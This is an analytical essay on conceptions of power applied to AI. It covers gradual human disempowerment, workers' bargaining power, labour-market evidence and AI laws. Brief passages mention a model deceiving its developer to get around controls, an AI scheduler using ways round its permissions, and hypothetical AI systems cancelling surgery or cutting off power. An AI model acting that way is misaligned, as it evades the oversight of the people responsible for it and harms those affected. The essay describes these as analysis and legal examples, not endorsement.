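People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also influence them implicitly, because an economy or a state that runs on human work has to keep people able and willing to do it. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment largely on this implicit influence. On this view, institutions have served people partly because they needed people. They suggest that we easily overlook this influence because we have never seen what happens without it.

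They illustrate the economic part with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay them, and she can usually pay because somebody pays her for her own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. If AI systems did most of the work, wages would shrink, and producers would have less reason to care what former workers wanted unless those workers got money in some other way.

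Explicit influence would shrink as well. If households buy 70% of what a company sells, a boycott that removes a tenth of their purchases cuts the company's sales by 7%. If households buy only 20%, because the company mostly supplies other firms' AI operations, an equally widespread boycott cuts sales by 2%.

This can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human decisions about purchasing may lose business to a rival whose software decides faster. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety obligations for human staff but not for software. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and makes automation more attractive. Wages may not fall at first. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before AI can do all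 of them.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and a recipe or a way of settling quarrels may spread because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideas spread too, but if an ideology ruined its followers, there would eventually be too few people left to pass it on. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even consumed much of the world's content, an ideology could keep spreading after ruining its followers.

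Kulveit and colleagues mention an early and fairly harmless example of an idea that spreads easily through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile character called Sydney. Users shared its conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so it is poor evidence that culture could do without a human audience.

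People might also enjoy more art and entertainment than ever while having less influence over how culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists use modern tools to produce and share remarkable work, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. The comparison fits the outcome better than the cause, because these peoples lost their influence largely through conquest and law.

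A loss in one domain can also cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying governments and changing public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a good remedy can create a new weakness. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the state for money. The state would no longer depend on their taxes, and would have less need of them as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic remedy works only as long as the state still serves its citizens.

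These connections could also help people, since voters who still controlled the state could use it to protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions sometimes restrain one another but argue that nothing makes them do so for people's benefit. That is a good reason not to count on such restraint, though it does not show how often the restraint would fail.

### Whether somebody acts after all

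Companies and governments choose to use AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues present a largely deterministic picture in which technology drives society. It borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through.

In the strike case, the firm that writes the software and the insurer's managers who decide to stop making offers cause the handlers to lose power, but this is different from exercising power over them. An engineer who builds a bridge may end a ferryman's power to hold up traffic without being able to make the ferryman do anything. Under Lukes's early definition, however, any effect on people that is contrary to their interests is an exercise of power. The software firm would then have exercised power over the handlers, and anyone who opened a second bakery in a small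 town would have exercised power over the owner of the first.

Identifying who acts still matters for responsibility and prevention. If every insurer buys the system because its rivals have, a single insurer that refuses may only lose customers, but a regulator could set rules for all of them.

The critique is stronger on conflict. Its point is that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, as if people would slide towards disaster without seriously resisting. But people act on what they expect. Depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who believe AI will make them powerless may organise while they still have some power.

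*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how the Writers Guild of America made generative AI a central issue in its 2023 strike instead of leaving it to management. A Danish agreement for cleaners makes the company responsible for decisions its algorithms make and lets workers challenge them through the country's labour dispute system. A 2021 Spanish law entitles employees' representatives to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions and access to jobs. According to the same work, such responses are uneven and still cover only a minority of workers.

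These successes show that the loss is not inevitable, but bargaining may not keep working. The writers went on strike when AI could hardly have replaced them, much like the union before the software firm released its system. Rules that workers win at that stage may outlast their bargaining power, since a law or contract does not lapse when an employer finds a substitute. But employers may be in a stronger position when a contract comes up for renewal.

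### Votes and property

People may lose their importance as workers but keep their rights as citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, maintains that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The strike case gives some reason for caution, because the handlers still have the legal right to strike, but striking no longer has an effect.

A strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, so a substitute for that labour weakens it directly. Voting, however, depends on officials, courts and candidates following the rules for counting votes and obeying the result. A retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's, although no employer needs the retired person. If AI did everyone's job tomorrow, M for voting would remain the same as long as officials still followed those rules. But a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes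 might have less to lose by ignoring an election. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slower way that voters could lose power, in which politicians still make the decisions in name but rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main published reply to their economic argument, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some people will still own land, companies and computers. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income goes to human owners. Even if the systems earned wages, competition could keep those wages low because AI workers are easy to copy, and governments could tax those wages. On this view, the economic argument shows that power may become concentrated among a few people, but not that humanity as a whole will lose it.

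Both sides could be right. Suppose 100 people produce an income of 100, of which 60 is wages that they share equally and 40 goes to ten of them who own all the capital. Each owner receives 4.6 and everyone else 0.6. Then AI doubles total income to 200 and eliminates wages. Humanity still receives all of the income, but each owner now gets 20 and the other ninety people get nothing. Those ninety have also lost their means of bargaining for more.

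Suppose the government now taxes the owners at 50% and shares the proceeds among all 100 people. Each of the ninety receives 1, which is more than they used to earn. They are better off, but while they could once have refused to work if someone cut their pay, they have nothing comparable to withhold if the government cuts this payment. They can vote against the cut, so their ability to prevent it depends almost entirely on whether their votes still count.

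Owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power through a period of rapid growth, just as industrial entrepreneurs overtook the English landed aristocracy. But this example supports the reply in one respect, because the aristocrats lost their power to other people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore challenges Kulveit and colleagues to explain how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose power. If their AI systems were aligned and truthful, the systems would warn them, and such a small group should be able to coordinate. The post is presented as rough notes. Its guess is that such a loss, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition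 to be harder to escape, because a leader who slows down may fall behind one who doesn't. Neither side has measured how strong that pressure is. The disagreement may hardly matter to an insurance clerk, who loses her influence whether or not the leaders keep theirs.

Some writers propose giving people something new to withhold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states give each citizen a key to a share of computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease out. The paper compares this with workers' current power to withhold their labour. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that people pool their data and bargain over it together, which would give them bargaining power that no individual has.

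These proposals could raise M again, but only while somebody needs what people hold. If a million citizens switched off their shares of computing power, it would have little effect if companies had plenty of their own. Data has a similar weakness, because people can withhold new data but not what companies have already collected. The state that issued the keys to the shares of computing power might also be able to cancel them, whereas no government can reassign a worker's skill to someone else.

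### Powers that people could not have used

The handlers had a union that could call a strike, but many workers do not. One might doubt that people lose anything when AI removes a power they could never have organised themselves to use. Suppose 10,000 delivery riders could stop a city's deliveries by refusing to work on the same day, but they have never met and none of them would risk going first. Their position is much like that of the tenants with damp flats. If robots take over the deliveries, M for a joint strike falls from a high value, but the riders could not have organised that strike anyway.

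But the riders can also act separately. A rider who finds the pay too low can quit, and if enough riders do so, the company has to pay more to replace them. This is part of what thezvi means in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* when he says that people's influence rests on strikes, rebellions and votes, and also on the possibility that they won't be around to do the work. Robots would also remove this influence, which doesn't depend on the riders being organised.

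The riders may also have been closer to organising than they looked. If a few of them had started a group chat, they might have formed a union the following year. Automation would end that possibility too. The riders would lose something even if a union was unlikely, just as someone who loses a lottery ticket before the draw loses a chance of winning.

Software can make it harder for workers to organise long before it replaces any of them. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that algorithmic management breaks up shared bargaining positions, because a platform can set pay and conditions for each worker separately. Riders who each see a different rate on their phones have less of a common complaint. But here the company does exercise power over the riders, so this is a more familiar kind of loss.

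### Evidence that bargaining power is falling

The best recent data on jobs come from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

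Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations therefore ended up about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for people's work. Base pay did not adjust in the same way.

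It is less clear that AI caused the gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees. That counts against AI as the main cause, because those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. According to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), unemployment among recent graduates was still only a little over 5%.

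Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they account for remote work and exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated AI's effect. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, which gives some support to an explanation involving AI but is not conclusive.

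Even if AI caused the whole gap, employment would be only an indirect sign of power. In the strike case, every handler keeps her job while the union loses nearly all its influence. Conversely, if a company automates most of a process but still needs ten people to check the results, those ten may be able to stop the business, as 200 people once could. Experienced workers whose jobs AI complements may therefore be gaining bargaining power while beginners lose the chance to get any.

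Stable pay is similarly ambiguous. Workers may be bargaining as effectively as before, or employers may find it easier to leave posts unfilled than to cut current workers' pay. In that case, young people who are never hired have no employer to put pressure on.

Adoption figures measure something closer to dependence, but they can overstate or understate how much power workers have lost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies that put the share of American workers using AI at nearly 50%, but many of these workers may be using it to become more useful to their employers. The insurance company has not adopted AI, yet the union loses its power merely because the company could. In NACE's *The impact of AI on the early career labor market*, just over a quarter of the employers surveyed say that AI has reduced the need for tasks that entry-level workers performed, and slightly more than half have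 discussed how AI could substitute for some early-career tasks. The second figure may be a better indicator of bargaining power, because an employer who has only discussed a substitute may already negotiate differently.

Labour's share of national income should fall if workers in general are losing bargaining power to the owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, but FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) claims that AI is reinforcing a long-standing shift of income from labour to capital. The two evidently disagree about the trend before AI, which makes it hard to say what AI has added. A century-long average also cannot show a change that began a few years ago.

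The share could also fall some time after workers lose bargaining power. The handlers' wages don't change when the software is released, so their share of the company's income stays the same, possibly until their next contract. Together, this evidence gives reason to worry about people entering exposed occupations. It doesn't show that workers in general have lost bargaining power, though it would look much the same if some of them had.

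### Finding the loss before a conflict

The handlers would learn from a strike how little power they had left, but by then they would have lost their wages and perhaps their jobs. To measure how much the company still needs them before a strike, an independent tester could give the AI system a thousand old claims, compare its decisions with the handlers', and check how long it takes to connect the system to the company's records. If the system handles the claims well and takes a day to connect, the company can survive a long strike. If it fails on one claim in five, and those are the complicated ones, the union still has considerable power.

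In companies that already use AI, ordinary absences can provide similar evidence without anyone making a threat. Suppose that payments to customers used to be a week late whenever flu struck a fifth of the staff, but this year the same number are ill and the payments arrive on time. The company now depends less on its staff.

To estimate M itself, a researcher needs to know how employers respond to threats. She can't assign strike threats at random, but many union contracts expire on dates that the two sides fixed years earlier, before anyone knew when a capable AI system would appear. She could compare how much a strike vote added to pay settlements before and after such a system's release, in occupations that AI can replace and those it can't. If that amount fell more in the replaceable occupations, it would be good evidence that workers there had lost power. She would have to allow for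 unions that stop making threats because they see their position weakening. The remaining threats would come from the strongest unions, so the loss would look smaller than it was.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of widely consumed content that people create. Most of these figures measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have lost. A board might let software make nearly all its decisions and still be able to reverse any of them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose a more direct measure, which is how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. That would mean checking, for example, whether a change of government still changes what the tax office and the police do.

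One observation would not be enough, because people may lose power in many small steps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice they were losing control of military systems until they had already ceded authority. It suggests tracking such systems over time with methods like those used in forecasting. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with the help of AI. That is reassuring only if they notice the problem while they can still act. For example, a union that learns this year that its next strike will fail can use its present contract to ask for guarantees.

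But the company may not know how well the software works. As long as its managers believe that a strike would halt the business, they will keep making offers, and the union still has most of its power over their decisions. A published test showing that the software works well could end that power within a day, so a union that commissioned such a test might prefer not to publish the result.

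## Which conception suits which judgement

A union preparing for pay talks, a court deciding who should compensate an injured worker and a voter wondering whether the economy is fair may all ask who has power, but they need different facts. Morriss argued that people ask about power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes. In the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes says Morriss was the only author he could find who had asked why we need the concept.

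### Precautions, blame and the quality of a society

For practical purposes, we want to know what others could do for us or to us, and what we could achieve ourselves. Brian Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. A spy offering a bribe needs to know which official could stop an arms sale, and it hardly matters whether that official has ever stopped one.

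Lukes adds that such knowledge has several levels. We may know an official's formal powers, what she can really do given her situation and character, and what she might do under pressure or when she behaves irrationally. Similarly, a hospital that installs an AI system to schedule operations needs to know what the system has permission to do, what it can do in practice (including ways round its permissions), and how it behaves when half the staff are ill and its instructions conflict. These are facts about unused capacity, so the dispositional conception suits anyone planning precautions.

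Suppose the system cancels an urgent operation and the patient dies. The political theorist Terence Ball held that when we call someone powerful, we assign her responsibility for outcomes that affect other people's interests. Morriss thought the connection was mainly negative: people can escape blame by showing they lacked the power to prevent what happened, much as an alibi shows that a suspect couldn't have committed the crime. But having the power isn't enough to make someone blameworthy. Forty people at the hospital may have been able to reverse the cancellation, though most had no reason to look at the schedule.

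To assign blame, the hospital therefore needs to know what people did and failed to do, and what would have happened otherwise. Dahl's comparison suits this purpose well. Lack of power is not always an excuse. A manager who had switched off the system's alerts could not have known about the cancellation in time, but he would still be to blame for not knowing.

In a case like this, perhaps nobody decided anything on the night itself. In the discussion paper *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) suggest looking for the people who set the system's objectives, chose its data, fixed the thresholds at which it acts and designed the means of overriding it. These are sensible people to consider, though the list doesn't help to divide the blame among them.

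Lukes connects power with responsibility more closely than Morriss does. In many large cities, people on ordinary incomes can't find decent homes because of the uncoordinated choices of renters, lenders, developers and planners. Nobody intended this result, but Lukes counts politicians as powerful if they could remedy it and don't. On this view, a minister who could protect the claims handlers in the strike case but does nothing has power in the matter, even if she has never heard of them.

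The evaluative purpose is to judge how good a society is for its members. Morriss says we can do this by asking how far people are able to meet their own needs and wants, or how far they are free from the power of others. A farmer whose well has dried up may be unable to feed her family even though nobody has power over her. Morriss holds that it counts against a society if its members would have more power under different social arrangements, whether or not anyone is to blame.

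Lukes agrees that it is a mistake to assume that powerless people must be victims of powerful ones, and he calls this mistake the "paranoid fallacy". But he doubts that we can separate the two issues. He suggests that we see powerlessness as unjust, not just unlucky, because we believe somebody could reduce it. In *Nobody to Shoot* (2012), a dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, he argues that power belongs to agents whom others can reasonably hold responsible.

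Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, objects that Lukes's approach leaves out many unequal social constraints on people's freedom. She would judge power relations by how far they let the people affected help shape and reshape them. By this standard, the city in the budget case does badly even in a year when every resident is content. Neither a capability test nor an accident report would reveal the problem, because it concerns what residents can decide. The collective conception is useful here because people usually have to act together to change the rules they live under.

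### What triggers a legal duty

Legislators have similar purposes, and the trigger for a legal duty often shows which purpose it serves. Some duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk to test the model, reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Both laws impose these duties because of what the models may be able to do, although they use training compute to help identify the models.

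Other duties apply once an incident occurs. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports help establish who did what, which is necessary for assigning blame.

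An event can also reveal a capacity before anyone is hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This part of the definition depends on something the model did, but its purpose is largely precautionary.

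A third kind of duty depends on a person's rights. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. An explanation may help someone challenge a decision, but the right to contest it comes from an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and covers only some fully automated decisions. The California act gives people no right to contest AI decisions about them.

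This sorting leaves out many of the AI Act's duties, because the Act classifies many systems as high-risk by their intended use. A system that decides who gets public benefits is high-risk even if its abilities are modest. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it may have little practical effect before those dates.

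Of the three test cases, these laws do most about the grid. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which probably include the grid system. However, the right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure, so residents couldn't use it if they were cut off. In the budget case, residents who want a stadium would also struggle to use the right, because it belongs to individuals and the budget isn't a decision about any one of them. In the strike case, the insurance company has not put the software into service, so neither law requires it to do anything. Both laws deal with dangerous capabilities and incidents much more fully than with what people can decide together.

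### Whether the choice is itself a value judgement

Lukes could object that choosing a conception to suit a purpose only moves the disagreement elsewhere. He calls power "essentially contested", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly. Lukes argues that all talk of power rests on the idea that A affects B. But people affect one another all the time, so we have to decide which effects are significant, and he thinks this decision depends on moral and political values.

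Suppose an AI news feed gradually leads its readers to want longer prison sentences. Two people could agree about every article the readers saw and still judge the feed differently. One, who takes people's interests to be whatever they now want, may conclude that the feed serves its readers, while the other, who asks what they would have wanted without the feed, may conclude that it has power over them.

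Morriss thinks that many apparent disagreements about power are only differences of purpose. The CIA and a worried democrat want to know different things about a society. A utilitarian who celebrates people's power to satisfy their wants does not contradict a romantic who regrets their lack of power to develop themselves. Lukes accepts that different perspectives call for different conceptions, but he holds that some disputes remain, because reasonable people can agree on the facts and still disagree about where power lies. Lukes and Haglund apply this view even to definitions presented as purely analytic.

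Lukes also warns that a conception of power can help the powerful by hiding how their power works. An AI company might commit the exercise fallacy by judging its models' power only by the harm they had done, then say that it had chosen the conception that suited its purpose. So people have to defend the purpose for which they choose a conception, especially when others will bear the risk.

Still, values have less influence once the purpose is clear. A resident who wants cheap electricity and a neighbour who hates being at anyone's mercy can agree that the grid system could cut them off and that they couldn't prevent it, even though they disagree about how much this matters. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* defends this separation with Dahl's argument that we can define power and interests independently and still say everything we want about how they are connected.

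Baldwin notes that Lukes gave up his early definition, on which A's power over B must be contrary to B's interests. Lukes came to accept that power can benefit the person subject to it, as when a parent uses it for a child's good. A counterexample can therefore improve a definition without anyone changing their politics. Baldwin also claims that the later definition requires power to benefit A, which would make it hard to discuss Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. This seems unfair, because the later definition refers to agents furthering their own interests "and/or" affecting those of others.

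Gallie's general thesis is also in doubt. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, judges that attempts to show that such concepts exist have arguably failed. If so, we have less reason to think that argument could never settle a dispute about power, though people's values may still affect which conception they prefer.

In *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, Morriss (2006) proposes that Lukes could rescue his argument by realising that he is not using a concept of power at all. This fits Lukes's own concession that his original book dealt only with how some people secure the compliance of those they dominate. If the dispute about the news feed is about domination, people can first find out how much the feed can change its readers' opinions, and then argue about whether that amounts to dominating them.

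### Whether one basic concept would be enough

One could also object that we don't need to choose between conceptions, because every use of the word "power" shares a single concept. Parietti holds that there is only one overarching notion of power, which is always power to do something, and that we should keep moral judgements about particular cases separate from it. Even Lukes accepts a generic concept, on which having power means being able to make or receive any change, or to resist it. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* likewise seeks a single definition that leaves room for substantive debates about power.

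But even if we accept a basic concept, we still have to choose. By Lukes's generic definition, the grid system has power, but so do a thermostat and a resident whose thick coat lets her resist the cold. To say anything useful about the grid, we have to specify which changes we mean, in what conditions and for whom, and our purpose guides these choices. Parietti himself says that a correct concept of power gives us no knowledge of the facts and only helps us avoid errors.

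Haugaard (2010), in *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, takes the opposite view from Parietti. He thinks the uses of "power" resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. If he is right, we have even more reason to say which kind of power we mean.

The basic concept of power sets some limits on which conception people can choose. A mayor can't count the residents' luck in the budget case as power just because doing so would help her defend the system. People also need to keep to one conception within an argument. Someone who argues that an AI system must have caused last week's power cut because it could shut down a hospital has switched from what the system can do to what it did.

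### The three cases compared

The table applies the three conceptions to one question about each case.

| Case | Relational | Dispositional | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid:** does the system have power over the residents? | Unclear: it could affect them, but there are no past cut-offs from which to measure the effect. | Yes: it could cut off any district, and nobody could block it in time. | No: it controls switches, but this is not people acting together. |
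| **Budget:** do the residents have power? | No: nothing they do changes the system's decisions. | No: they could not get a different budget if they tried. | Perhaps: they may still act together, though this does not affect the budget. |
| **Strike:** have the handlers lost power? | Yes: their threat no longer leads the company to offer more. | Yes: they can still stop work, but can no longer win better pay by doing so. | No, in Arendt's sense: they are as ready as ever to act together. |

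When the verdicts differ, the purpose of the judgement helps decide which to use. If a resident of the city with the AI-run grid is deciding whether to buy a generator, she should go by the dispositional verdict, because "unclear" in the relational column means only that data are missing. Nobody is to blame for a blackout that has not happened, but the company may deserve blame for connecting the system to the switches without giving anyone a way to stop it. A union leader preparing for pay talks would be foolish to rely on the collective verdict, but if she were planning to campaign for a law to protect the handlers' jobs, she would need to know how many of them would still turn up.
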